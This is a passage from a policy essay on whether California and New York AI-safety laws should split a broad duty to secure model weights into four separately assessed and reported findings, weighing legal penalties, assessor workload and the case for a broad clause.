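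Legal risk could be a bigger concern. If a court treated every "not shown" as a separate violation, a requirement split into four parts could bring penalties of up to $4 million instead of $1 million. Companies would press their assessors for favourable findings, and assessors might become lenient, as juries did when punishments were harsh. The law should therefore specify that an honest "not shown" is not a violation in itself. Penalties should apply to false findings, unrecorded exceptions and missed closing dates.

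An assessor would make four findings instead of one, but much of the evidence would overlap. The same access logs are relevant to both copying and alteration by insiders, and one team of testers can attempt both from outside. The assessor could no longer weigh a strong part against a weak one, and would have to defend each finding separately if the company disputed it. Some assessors may welcome this, since clients would find it harder to dispute a specific failed test than a general impression.

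The regulator would have little to read. If ten developers each reported four findings a quarter, it would receive 160 findings a year. Checking them would be harder, and California would need a few people who understand model security, can handle confidential registers and are willing to question a company's account. The state's Office of Emergency Services already receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, so it could plausibly receive the registers too.

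### The case for leaving the clause broad

A broad clause covers attacks that nobody has listed. For example, someone who breaks into a developer's servers might run an unguarded model there without copying or altering the weights. The four parts would not cover this, and the present wording does not clearly cover it either, but a court could read an even broader duty, such as "secure the model weights", to include it.

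Publishing gaps could also help attackers, but SB 53's redaction provision could let a company withhold from the public which part is missing while giving the state the full profile.

A broad duty may also discourage companies from doing only the minimum. New York's original wording would have let an attorney general argue after a disaster that a safeguard the law did not list had obviously been appropriate, and fear of that argument might have made developers more careful.

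These are good reasons to keep a broad duty in the law, but weaker reasons to keep the report on it broad. California could leave the phrase on weights as it is and put the four findings in a standard reporting form, which officials could revise as they learned more. The accord's signatories would not need to wait for California, because they have to adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January and could include the four findings in those standards.
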